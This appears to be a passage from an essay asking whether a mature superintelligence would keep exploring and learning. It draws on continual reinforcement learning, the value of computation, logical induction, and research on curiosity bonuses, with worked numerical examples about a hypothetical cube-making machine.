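A real agent would also have to estimate h. Suppose it began by treating every value of h as equally likely and has seen no change in n periods. It should then put the chance of a change in the next period at about 1/n. With the same costs as before, it would check about every 3,200 periods after a million periods without a change, and about every 3.2 million after a trillion. It would never stop checking, but the share of its time spent checking would shrink toward zero. The algorithm in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) similarly explores in bouts, with gaps that grow roughly as the square root of the time since it last detected a change. When it detects another change, it starts again with short gaps.

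Only unpredictable change has this effect. If the machine knows exactly how a star will age, it can plan for those changes without observing the star again.

### Worlds larger than the agent

A machine can also lack knowledge in a world that never changes. Suppose the cube machine can hold a detailed model of only one star system at a time. When it moves to the next system, it overwrites the old model, so it has to learn the first system again if it comes back.

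The computer scientists Khurram Javed and Rich Sutton think most agents are in a similar position. The Canadian AI institute Amii summarises their *big world hypothesis* as the view that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls this obvious because the world contains many other agents. He concludes that an agent must rely on severe approximations and keep retuning them to whichever part of the world it is in.

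A superintelligence could have an enormous memory, but it would still be part of the world it was trying to model. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) points out that an exact model of the world would have to include every detail of the agent, so the self-model alone would be as big as the agent. This rules out a straightforward exact copy but not a very good summary, since a billion identical furnaces, for example, need only one description and a count.

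Whether an environment counts as changing can depend on how much the agent remembers. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) call an environment non-stationary for an agent if new observations keep bringing information about the future that its memory lacks. The same environment could hold nothing new for an agent that remembered everything. They acknowledge that even in a non-stationary environment, a small agent may have reason to stop learning. If everything in its history is equally informative about the future, it gains nothing by replacing an old memory with a new one. They think the real world isn't like this. In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung shows that someone with limited memory may do best to ignore some information in a big world, though never in a small one. So even in a world too large to learn, a good agent may not stay open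 to all new information.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines the kind of problem in which reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, never ends. The paper starts with a set of fixed ways of behaving, called a *basis*, and treats learning as switching among them in response to experience. An agent is a continual learner if it never settles permanently on one member of the basis, whatever happens to it. A problem is one of *continual reinforcement learning* if all the best agents for it are continual learners.

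In their example, an agent moves around a grid whose walls and rewards switch among ten layouts. The chance of a switch is 0.001 per step, as in the checking example, and the agent is not told which layout it is in. They compared two versions of a standard learning method over 250 runs. The version that adjusted its estimates at a constant rate earned more than the version whose adjustments shrank over time.

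But the definition depends on the choice of basis. Suppose the cube machine switches between processes A and B based on its regular checks. If the basis contains only "always use A" and "always use B", the machine never settles, so it is a continual learner. If the basis also contains "check every 100 periods and use the better process", the machine has settled on that rule and counts as having stopped learning, although its behaviour is the same. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from one special case, any continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. They respond that the choice isn't arbitrary in practice, because limits on memory and computing power restrict what designers can build. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed systems should keep learning when their performance can be measured, also notes that changing the set of policies or the learning rule can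 change the classification.

### Putting the agent inside the world

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) build the agent out of its environment, so it can never outgrow its world, however large engineers make it. The environment is an unbounded collection of cells that can carry out any computation. Every cell follows the same rule, which depends only on nearby cells. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

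The agent is a finite patch of cells. Some receive input, some produce output, and the others hold its internal state, or memory. The rule that runs the world also runs the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such a patch is equivalent to an ordinary agent that sees only part of its environment. A patch of any size has finite memory in an infinite world, so there is always some behaviour it can't produce.

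That limit alone doesn't give the agent a reason to keep learning. They supply one with a goal they call *interactivity*:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

K(future) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the agent's inputs and outputs over some coming stretch of time. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so given the record of the agent's past. The score is the first length minus the second, so if the future takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 200 given the past, the score is 800. A machine that repeats one action in a constant environment scores near zero because its future is simple to describe even without the past. A machine that chooses its actions by coin toss also scores near zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future.

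Their first theorem states that the highest interactivity an agent can reach is between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, give or take a constant. An agent that seeks interactivity can therefore always benefit from more capacity.

No algorithm can compute K in general, so their second theorem uses a substitute based on prediction errors. It compares two copies of a predictor of the agent's behaviour, one frozen and one that keeps learning. The agent's score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's, so totals of 9 and 2 give a score of 7. According to the theorem, an agent trying to maximise this score does worse if it stops learning. If its predictor stops learning, the two copies stay identical and the score is zero. If its behaviour stops changing, the predictor can eventually predict that behaviour accurately, and the score falls.

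This follows almost directly from the choice of goal, which rewards the improvement that learning brings. The theorem covers only agents that seek interactivity. The cube machine could make identical cubes for a billion years and score close to zero on interactivity, but the low score wouldn't reduce the number of cubes it made. In the part of the proof about patches of cells, "learning" also means any update to the agent's internal state, so even a machine that only kept count of its cubes would be learning in this sense.

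An interactivity-seeker is closer to an agent with terminal curiosity, though Lewandowski and colleagues note that it isn't trying to build an accurate model of the world. The knowledge-seeking agent can run out of things to learn in a small world. An interactivity-seeker can avoid this by changing its own behaviour, which gives it something new to predict.

The experiments relied on this, since they included no outside world. At each step, a neural network received only its previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and produced the next action. A simple predictor forecast these actions. The researchers trained the network to act in ways that a frozen copy of the predictor would get wrong and a learning copy would get right. Networks with only linear layers continued to do this, producing actions that rose and fell in a shifting wave. Networks with a standard nonlinear component called ReLU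 collapsed into actions with no predictable structure. Adding layers to the linear networks raised their scores a lot, while widening the layers helped only slightly. The networks had at most four layers, and the researchers acknowledge that unstable training may partly explain the difference.

These experiments tested how well a learning method can keep adapting, not whether adapting helps with any other goal. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any behaviour with that level or less, including the behaviour that earns the most reward. If so, interactivity would indicate a useful ability, but an agent can be able to keep learning without having a reason to.

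### Upkeep and discovery

When the cube machine checks its processes every 100 periods, it repeats the same question, and its model already includes every possible answer. This is *upkeep*, which keeps a model current. *Discovery* adds something the model didn't contain, such as a new kind of process or a question the machine had not considered.

An agent can keep needing new information even when it has nothing left to discover about how its world works. In *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025) study an agent that estimates a hidden quantity from noisy readings while the quantity drifts at random. The agent knows exactly how the drift and the noise work, so the readings teach it nothing about them. It still needs every new reading because the quantity has moved since the last one.

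*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes a form of curiosity that rewards an agent for improving how well its model predicts and compresses its observations, and not for surprise alone. Random drift would keep surprising Wen and colleagues' agent forever, but under this scheme the agent would earn no further reward once its estimates were as good as the noise allowed.

Upkeep is therefore enough to keep a mature agent seeking information, but it may look more like reading a thermometer than doing science. This holds for any goal, provided the agent knows all the ways its world can change. But an agent whose rivals keep inventing things has to make discoveries of its own to keep up with them. Relearning a forgotten star system is a borderline case, because the agent once knew the answers but its present model doesn't contain them.

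### Ignoring detail and taming the world

A world can be too large to model and still contain little that an agent needs to know. Kumar and colleagues measure an agent by how well it predicts all its observations, but the cube machine needs only the predictions that could change what it does.

Wen and colleagues show how an agent with limited memory should choose what to track. Suppose its goal depends on two quantities. Weighted by importance to the goal, the information the agent could use has a variance of 16 for the first quantity and 1 for the second. In the simplest version of the problem, each bit of memory used for a quantity cuts the error from forgetting it to a quarter. An agent with two bits should use both for the first quantity and ignore the second, which reduces the first error from 16 to 1. The two errors are then equal, so the agent should divide any further memory between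 the quantities.

How much detail an agent can ignore depends on what it has to do. *General agents need world models* shows that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that a wider range requires a more accurate model. An agent with one simple task might need a much less accurate one. The cube machine is in between, because its terminal goal is simple but mining a galaxy involves many different instrumental goals. An agent that cared about the welfare of every wild animal could ignore far less than the cube machine, and one with terminal curiosity might want the detail for its own sake.

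A powerful agent could also make its surroundings easier to predict. The cube machine might build its furnaces in sealed chambers, purify all its ore to the same standard and take apart any star that flared without warning. In the checking example, the machine loses at least √(2khL), or 0.1 cubes, per period because of change. If it made changes 100 times less frequent, the minimum loss would fall to 0.01, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.09 cubes per period for that stability. It would then check every 1,000 periods instead of every 100, because it would have less to learn.

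Making the world predictable works best for an agent that controls its surroundings and doesn't mind if they are dull. An agent that wanted people to live freely would have to accept much unpredictability, and an interactivity-seeker would lose by making its whole life predictable. The cube machine wouldn't object to a dull galaxy, but it might not be able to impose one on a rival as strong as itself. Each could gain by being hard for the other to predict. Unless they reached an agreement that both could verify, they might keep inventing new strategies and studying each other's for as long as the contest lasted.

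## Learning by thinking: the value of further computation

Even if the galaxy never changed and held no rivals, the cube machine could still have a great deal to learn by thinking. The rules of chess determine the best opening move, but someone who knows every rule still doesn't know which move it is. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could calculate 200 million positions per second, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). It still had to choose its moves long before it had worked out all their possible consequences.

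*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the starting state of its universe, but can work out their consequences only very roughly. A superintelligence could be in the same position. Uncertainty about what your own beliefs imply is called *logical uncertainty*.

### Facts that need no observation

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer whose program you know to show that thinking alone can resolve some uncertainty. You might be unsure of the computer's output because it depends on a coin toss you didn't see. Thinking won't settle that, so you have to look at the coin. Or you might be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and you haven't done the calculation. You can work that out without observing anything.

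Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the second kind of ignorance, because it requires you to be at least as sure of anything that follows from a belief as you are of the belief itself. The digits of pi follow from arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. AIXI is a reasoner of this kind. It has unlimited processing power, so unlike any real machine, it never has anything to learn by thinking.

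Garrabrant and colleagues designed an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and sets prices so that no reasonably fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. If it finds no pattern in the distant digits of pi, it learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a good method of this kind can never finish, because a reasoner can always learn more logical facts by thinking longer.

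So a mature superintelligence can't run out of things to learn, however well it understands physics. It might even keep doing experiments. Suppose the cube machine knows the equations that govern every alloy, but solving them for a new alloy would take a year of computation, while melting a sample would take an hour. It would melt the sample, even though what it knew already implied the answer.

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* doesn't assess whether any of these facts are worth the effort, since it doesn't select what to compute.

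### What a thought is worth

An agent with a goal can treat thinking as one more use of its resources. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, proposed that a program should choose its search steps the same way it chooses its actions in the world. The *value of computation* is the expected gain from thinking longer before acting, minus the value of the resources the thinking uses. This gain is like the value of information, but the information comes from a calculation instead of an experiment. Choosing what to think about by its value of computation is called *rational metareasoning*.

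Suppose a chess player believes that move A gives a 60% chance of winning and move B gives 50%. Ten minutes of analysis has a 20% chance of showing that B really gives 90%, and will otherwise show that it gives 40%. The player would switch to B only in the first case, so the analysis raises the expected chance of winning from 60% to 66%. If having ten minutes less later in the game reduces that chance by two percentage points, the value of computation is four points. If the analysis could never raise B above 55%, it couldn't change the move, and the player would just lose the two points.

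*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) gives the procedure that follows from this: the program repeatedly runs the computation with the highest net expected benefit, stops when none has a positive one, and makes the best move it has found. In a small test at the board game Othello, a program built this way won six of eight games against a standard search that looked six moves ahead, while examining about a sixtieth as many positions.

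Researchers now apply the idea to language models. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the value of computation to decide how much reasoning to do on a problem. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which studies agents that operate ordinary computer programs, concludes that more computation is not an objective in itself.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) point out in *Selecting Computations* that every pull of a lever in a bandit problem is a real action with real consequences, whereas the computing resources a simulation uses usually don't depend on how good or bad the simulated action is. This difference matters for a cautious agent. The cube machine can simulate a reactor that might destroy it as safely as one that won't, so it may keep thinking about dangerous options long after it has stopped testing them, though its simulations are only as accurate as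 the model behind them.

Hay and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an ideal agent thinks about a decision. If each step of computation has a fixed cost and the stakes are bounded, then

expected number of steps ≤ value of perfect information / cost per step

If knowing everything relevant would gain the machine 1,000 cubes and each step loses it one, it will take at most 1,000 steps on average. It will stop with probability 1, but there may be no fixed number of steps by which it is certain to have stopped. Suppose it is comparing a process that works half the time with one that works either a third or two-thirds of the time, and it simulates the second process until successes or failures lead by two. The chance that it is still undecided falls to about 1 in 3,300 after 20 simulations but never reaches zero.

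The limit disappears if thinking is free, as it could be for Bostrom's agent once it has made its 32 paperclips.

Real agents will fall short of this ideal, and some will stop thinking too soon. Russell and Wefald simplified their calculations by valuing each computation as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues show that this rule tends to stop too early because it often takes several computations to change an agent's mind, just as one weak test was useless to the cube machine but four together were worth having. A better rule would look further ahead, but deciding what to think about also takes time, and Russell and Subramanian warn in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that it is often harder than the original decision. A superintelligence would probably rely on rules of thumb for when to stop thinking, as chess programs do, and those rules could be wrong.

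### Taylor's objection

In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, Jessica Taylor, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, used logical uncertainty to argue against his view of boredom. Taylor denied that humans get bored for arbitrary evolutionary reasons. Taylor argued that acquiring new logical information is a convergent instrumental goal for the ordinary reasons that make information valuable, because the information may turn out to resemble situations that an agent hasn't met yet. Taylor expected a paperclip maximiser to solve mathematical problems, analyse its own history (which includes ours), engineer very advanced technology, and play games that resemble meeting aliens or having part of itself drift away from its goals. Taylor predicted that someone could write many books about its lifetime that would be far more interesting than all the books on Earth so far.

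This objection is better than the claim that a mind must get bored to be intelligent, because it doesn't depend on the world being changeable or poorly understood. The paperclip maker in Yudkowsky's story, which gets diminishing returns from thinking, could understand physics perfectly and still not know how to negotiate with a civilisation it had never imagined.

But the ordinary reasons that make information valuable also limit how much of it is worth having. Suppose the cube machine must give up one cube to play a war game, and what it learns would save a million cubes in a particular crisis that has a one in ten million chance of happening. The game is worth a tenth of a cube, so the machine shouldn't play it. If the same lesson would save as many cubes in each of a thousand equally unlikely crises, the game is worth 100 cubes. Taylor's argument therefore works better for general knowledge,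 such as mathematics and the theory of strategy, than for an endless supply of particular puzzles.

The machine can also often wait until a crisis begins to think about it, if there will be time then. This saves it the effort of preparing for crises that never happen. It has reason to think ahead when it would have to respond quickly, or when the answer would change what it builds today. A mature superintelligence that thinks very fast might face few emergencies that are too sudden for it, although an attack by an equally fast rival could be one.

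In his reply, Yudkowsky didn't dispute the prediction about behaviour. He wasn't sure anybody would be there to see all this activity, and was certain nobody would be there to be happy about it or appreciate it, so he didn't consider it particularly worthwhile. Taylor had claimed only that the machine's existence would probably contain more of what humans value than history has so far, but much less than a future with a friendly AI. In the discussion of a later essay, *the obliqueness thesis*, Taylor still thought that something like a paperclip maximiser seemed possible. Taylor's objection therefore gives a reason to expect long-lasting information-seeking but no reason to expect terminal curiosity, since the machine would solve its mathematical problems to make paperclips.

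### Eighteen doublings

How long would it go on solving them? Suppose the cube machine has enough titanium and energy for an output worth R, but its furnace design wastes 8% of that. It can improve the design by thinking, and each doubling of its computation halves the waste. The first doubling uses resources worth c, the second 2c and the third 4c, so doubling n + 1 uses c × 2ⁿ.

After n doublings the waste is 0.08R/2ⁿ, and the next doubling would save half of it. That doubling is worthwhile when

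0.04R/2ⁿ > c × 2ⁿ

which is the same as 4ⁿ < 0.04R/c. If R is 10¹² times c, the right-hand side is 40 billion. Since 4¹⁷ is about 17 billion, the machine should make the eighteenth doubling. Since 4¹⁸ is about 69 billion, it should not make the nineteenth. By then it has spent about 262,000c, which is roughly a quarter of a millionth of R, and it wastes about 0.00003% of its output.

With a million times as much output at stake, the machine would double its thinking 28 times, so its thinking grows roughly as the square root of its resources, as research did in the earlier model with a limit. More thinking could become worthwhile if computation needed fewer resources, but the resources needed per computation would have to fall by a factor of four to justify each further doubling.

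The answer moves a long way if thinking helps more slowly:

| Effect of each doubling | Doublings made | Share of R spent on thinking | Waste left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the waste | 18 | about 1 part in 4 million | 0.00003% |
| Cuts the waste by a tenth | 29 | about 1 part in 1,900 | 0.4% |
| Cuts the waste by a hundredth | 30 | about 1 part in 930 | 5.9% |
| Adds 1% of R, with no limit | 34 | about 1 part in 58 | no limit to reach |

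When returns diminish slowly, the machine thinks far more and ends up further from a perfect furnace. In the third row, it stops with most of the original waste remaining, even though it knows better furnaces exist, because finding the next improvement would use more resources than it would save.

In the last row, the share stays between about 1% and 2% however large R becomes, so a machine with a galaxy's resources would devote billions of stars' worth of them to thought before it stopped.

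Nobody knows which row real engineering resembles, but chess provides one measurement. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that a program's rating rose from 1,658 without searching to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The first 10,000 searches added 1,456 points, and the next 90,000 added 137.

In a match, however, those 137 points would give a player about 69% of the points against an otherwise equal opponent, by the standard rating formula. The same small improvement that a furnace designer would ignore could decide a war between two superintelligences. If both sides made it, neither would gain an advantage, and both would have reason to think still harder. Taylor's war games are most likely to stay worthwhile if the machine has rivals it hasn't already defeated or made peace with.

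### Whether returns must diminish

Thinking does not always have diminishing returns. Suppose the cube machine is calculating which of 1,000 combinations opens a lock, checking them one at a time. Its first check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. After 500 failures, the next has a 1 in 500 chance. The value of each check rises until the machine finds the combination, then falls to zero. A difficult proof can be similar, since half a proof may be useless.

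The possible gain limits how much thinking is worthwhile in total. The machine in the furnace example can never gain more than the 8% it wastes, so by Hay and colleagues' theorem, it should use no more than 8% of R on average to think about the design, however the returns change along the way. This limit is easy to see with identical cubes. The available titanium can make only a certain number of them, and once the machine is close to that number, no discovery in mathematics can add much.

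A machine whose goal was to prove as many theorems as possible would have no such ceiling. Each theorem would count as much as the one before, and arithmetic alone has infinitely many, so the machine would keep computing for as long as it had energy. But this is not evidence about whether intelligence leads to curiosity, because the machine would value the computation for its own sake, whereas Taylor's argument relies on knowledge being useful.

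Even this machine might not discover much. If every theorem counts equally, it could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3, that 1 + 3 = 4, and so on. It would look for the method that used the least energy per theorem, stop looking when the search would use more energy than it saved, and then run that method until its energy ran out, much like the cube machine but producing sums instead of cubes. To keep it making discoveries, its designers would have to reward deep or surprising theorems, which would mean building in something close to terminal curiosity.

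## Whether training leaves a drive to explore

Designers have been building something like curiosity into learning machines since the early 1990s, mostly for practical reasons. In reinforcement learning, if the only reward is a single point for getting out of a large maze, an agent that starts by moving at random may never earn it, and then it has nothing to learn from. A *curiosity bonus* is an extra reward for meeting something new or unexpected, whether or not it helps with the task:

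total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The constant β sets the weight of the bonus. An AI that received such bonuses throughout its training might still have a drive to explore at maturity, even if its designers cared only about the task.

### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that don't

One common bonus rewards prediction error. The agent predicts what it will see next, and the bonus is the difference between its prediction and what it then sees. As it learns its way around a room, its errors and the bonus shrink, so it moves on. Quanta Magazine (2017) described research on this kind of curiosity at the University of California, Berkeley, using Super Mario Bros. According to MIT Technology Review, the Berkeley agent found its way around that game and a 3-D one surprisingly well with no other reward. It also learned to avoid getting killed, because dying cut its exploring short.

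Other bonuses depend on what the agent has done before. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) used one that shrinks with every repetition. For example, a bonus of 1/(n + 1) for an action the agent has already taken n times falls from 1 to 0.01 after 99 tries. They also used a recency bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. This bonus is 0.9 after ten steps and keeps rising towards 1 until the agent repeats the action there, however well it knows the place.

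*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) defines a place's novelty as −log of the share of the agent's visits that went there. An agent that divides its visits evenly among 100 places earns a novelty of log 100, or about 4.6, on every visit, however long it continues.

Noise can hold an agent's attention forever, as it could for the early knowledge-seeking agent. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests agents in a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells are predictable, and each cell in the other half shows 200 random black or white pixels that change on every visit. The best prediction for each pixel is halfway between black and white, so the paper calculates that the prediction error in these cells never falls below √200 × 0.5, about 7.07. An agent rewarded for prediction error eventually earns nothing from the predictable cells and about 7 per step from the random ones. *Beyond Noisy-TVs*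 (2025) describes a version of the problem in which the agent has a remote control and can turn on the noise whenever it likes.

The standard remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the fall in prediction error. An agent whose error drops from 9 to 8 gets a reward of 1, while an agent watching static gets no reward on average because its error doesn't fall.

| What the bonus rewards | Once the agent has learned a world with fixed rules | Once only noise is left |
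|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Falls to zero | Stays high |
| Learning progress | Falls to zero | Falls to zero on average |
| Few tries so far | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |
| A small share of all visits | Persists | Persists |
| A long time since the last try | Persists | Persists |

The effect of a curiosity bonus on a mature superintelligence depends on what the bonus rewards. Some bonuses would eventually give it no further reward, while others would keep rewarding it for revisiting places it already knew perfectly or for watching dice rolls.

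Measuring learning progress reliably is still a research problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes using a second model to track how the prediction error changes, while *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) estimates progress from changes inside the network. Rewards based on information gain can also fail. Mantiuk and colleagues put agents in a small world with slippery ice and deadly lava. The agent rewarded only for information gain explored the most thoroughly, but it kept trying to predict the ice perfectly and often slid into the lava. An agent rewarded only for control over its surroundings never left its starting position. Adding the two rewards together gave more discoveries per death.

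### Novelty bonuses for language models

Language models mostly explore in a cruder way. During reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, choosing words partly at random, and training makes the successful answers more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes this randomness, and bonuses for keeping it high, as the main sources of exploration. It reports strong results both with and without the bonuses.

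Several groups have tried adding curiosity to training. A method called CDE gives the model extra reward for answers to which it assigns low probability. According to the survey, a model can collect this kind of bonus by writing nonsense. *ExTra* (2026) avoids that by rewarding novelty only among correct answers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes its novelty bonus optional and gives it a weight of only 0.1. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many other methods, including bonuses modelled on the upper confidence bounds used in bandit problems. The survey found no study that compared the main curiosity methods on a shared benchmark, so it is hard to say how much any of them helps.

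*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* objects that many of these bonuses reward a model for varying its own output, when curiosity should be about how the world responds to what the agent does. If such a bonus did leave a lasting drive, I'd expect it to be a taste for unusual answers, which might never lead the model to investigate the world.

One exception it describes is WorldLLM, a system in which a language model keeps written hypotheses about how a simple environment behaves, revises them as it acts, and chooses its actions by curiosity alone. Plain prediction error worked best as the curiosity signal, and learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate.

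### Exploring with no bonus at all

Training may produce exploration even if exploration isn't rewarded. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents only to maximise task reward. They predicted that the agents would explore if the same problem recurs, the agent remembers what happened, and training credits the agent for benefits that arrive much later.

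The agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from its recent history. In the main test it faced a bandit problem with three levers, whose payoffs stayed fixed for a block of episodes. After each episode there was a 1/n chance that a new block would begin with different payoffs, so blocks lasted n episodes on average. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than random choice, and 1 means it did as well as an agent that knew the best lever from the start.

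| Mean block length | Trained agent | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 |

The agent beat Thompson sampling, a method that explores by design, when the payoffs stayed the same for long blocks of episodes. With a mean block length of 1, the payoffs changed after every episode, so nothing the agent learned was useful later, and its score was indistinguishable from chance.

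Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration vanishes when problems don't recur. The scores alone can't establish this, because Thompson sampling's score also falls to about zero, even though it never stops exploring. When there is nothing useful to learn, agents score the same whether or not they explore. The results do show that an agent can learn to explore well without an exploration bonus when exploring increases its reward.

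The agent's score also depended on how much of its history it could see. The score fell to −0.052 when the agent could see only the last 32 tokens (the small units in which a language model reads text). It scored 0.547 with 64 tokens and did best with 256, scoring 0.792, rather than with the maximum of 1,024. In a harder task, crossing a small grid with holes to reach a goal, cutting the memory from 1,024 tokens to 256 reduced the score from 0.670 to 0.120.

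For the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts trained another agent to ignore everything after the current episode, which left it no reason to gather information for later. It still explored in the bandit problem, and did about as well. They measured the *entropy* of its actions, meaning how unpredictable its choices were over repeated trials of the same problem. The choices were close to random at first and became more predictable as evidence accumulated.

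Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network was accidentally approximating Thompson sampling. Its estimate of a lever's value may vary with small details of its history, as if it were drawing from the range of plausible values. When it has little evidence, the estimates vary a lot and the agent tries different levers. With more evidence, the estimates vary less and the agent switches levers less often. They acknowledge that they haven't established this mechanism theoretically. The short-sighted agent also did less well in the grid, where it scored 0.408 against 0.670 for one that valued later episodes.

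If they are right, the short-sighted agent had something much like a curiosity drive. It favoured uncertain options without calculating the value of the information. But this tendency weakened as the uncertainty went away, so such a drive would give a mature agent little reason to keep exploring a world it knew.

The experiment provides limited evidence about training because the agents learned from records of random actions. The finished agents could explore without a bonus, but they never had to explore to gather their own training data.

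### Why a limited agent can do better with the wrong goal

Suppose a designer wants an agent to eat as many worms as possible. It seems obvious that the agent should get a reward for eating worms and for nothing else. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can be a serious mistake. They posed what researchers now call the *optimal reward problem*:

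best reward function = the r that maximises the expected value of F(the life of an agent that learns from r)

F is what the designer wants or what evolution selects for, and r is what the agent gets rewarded for. Since r can equal F, the best r can never do worse than F, and it can do much better if the agent has limits.

Their agent was a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and it couldn't keep track of where it had already looked. When it was rewarded only for eating, it ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. It got stuck because its faulty model led it to expect food where it had once found some. A bird that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward function they found weighted the recency bonus nearly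 seven times as heavily as eating, and the bird with that reward function ate about 409.

This is good evidence that a drive to explore can be worth having for life. The worms kept moving, so the bird always had to keep looking, and the recency bonus never faded.

But the advantage came from the bird's limits. Sorg and colleagues ran a longer version in which the bird with the recency bonus ate a worm about every 13 steps. An agent that could remember where it had looked, and plan accordingly, ate one about every 9 steps. That agent also searched constantly, because it calculated that searching was the way to find worms.

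In another test the bird could see the worm but could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. The bonus didn't help a bird that couldn't plan at all, or one that could plan eight steps, which was enough to reach any worm. It helped birds between these extremes a lot, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this pattern is general, and that the benefit of a separate internal reward disappears as an agent's limits disappear.

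A superintelligence would have limits because it would be smaller than its world, so some internal reward might still help it. That reward needn't resemble curiosity. Sorg and colleagues put an agent in a world with a dark room that its model couldn't represent. The best reward function included a small bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried and a penalty about twenty times as large for being in places it predicted badly. The agent did well by learning to avoid the room.

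### How a useful habit could outlast its use

The optimal reward problem is about which drive a designer should choose. Whether an agent would keep a drive that is no longer useful depends on where the drive is.

A sound that a rat has learned to associate with food becomes rewarding in itself, but it stops being rewarding if food no longer follows it. Singh and colleagues describe experiments in which the chance to explore, by contrast, kept its appeal without any further link to food, and in which rats crossed electrified grids to reach unfamiliar places. They conclude that evolution built in the motivation to explore.

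An AI may explore only because exploring has led to reward. If so, and if it keeps learning, it should explore less once the rewards stop. If its reward function directly rewards exploring, more experience won't remove the urge unless the bonus is of a type that fades.

Suppose an AI learns to investigate anything odd because that nearly always helped in training. Once its developers freeze its weights, nothing will correct the habit if it stops being useful. The habit might also become terminal curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that something like this could happen. In a footnote in If Anyone Builds It, they write that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about valuable information. They also imagine an AI that still wants its code to use memory elegantly long after the goal this served is gone.

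### A drive for childhood

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that a curiosity drive is probably essential early in training, but that an AI could later do without it. He expects developers to include one in a future AI's reward function because they will find that the AI doesn't learn well without it. Once the AI is intelligent enough to reflect on its own thinking, it can seek information because it knows that information is useful. Byrnes compares this to reading a mind-numbingly boring book because you need what's in it, even though curiosity would pull you away.

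If he were designing a humanlike AI purely for capability, he would give it a strong innate sense of boredom in "childhood" and gradually reduce that boredom to zero. By then the AI would have learned strategies that serve the same purpose more flexibly.

Someone objected that situations change, and that an AI without curiosity might miss the fire hose it needs to put out a fire. Byrnes replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI could notice that it was failing to look around and correct this. He compared it to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero learned when its queen was worth protecting without a built-in drive to protect it, although losing the queen is usually so bad that such a drive might seem necessary.

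The analogy works better for the mature AI than for the young one. AlphaZero could learn about queens because it played an enormous number of games and found out who won each one. An agent that is very rarely rewarded can't learn this way, which is why Byrnes wants the drive at the start. He claims only that developers could remove the drive later, and they might leave it in place if it did no obvious harm. But Byrnes sees a reason to remove it: he doesn't want a rescue robot torn between saving him from a fire and finding out how people behave when they burn.

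Developers can also fade the drive out more easily in some designs than in others. If an AI keeps learning from a reward function, they can lower β. If the drive exists only as a pattern in a trained network's weights, there may be no β to lower, and they would have to train the drive away.

### Conditions for curiosity to emerge

A long reply to Soares's post on curiosity, also published as the essay *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, doubts that AIs need the drive even when young. It treats curiosity as an adaptation that appears only under certain conditions:

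- The environment must be unpredictable enough that neither evolution nor a fixed routine can supply the answers, but not so unpredictable that learning is useless.
- The agent must be able to use what it learns. Plants are never curious, and herbivores aren't very curious.
- It must live long enough to repay the cost of learning, which may be why the young are more curious than the old.
- It must be able to remember what it finds.

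If any of these is missing, curiosity doesn't emerge. The list fits Rentschler and Roberts's results fairly well, since their agents needed recurring problems and enough memory to benefit from them.

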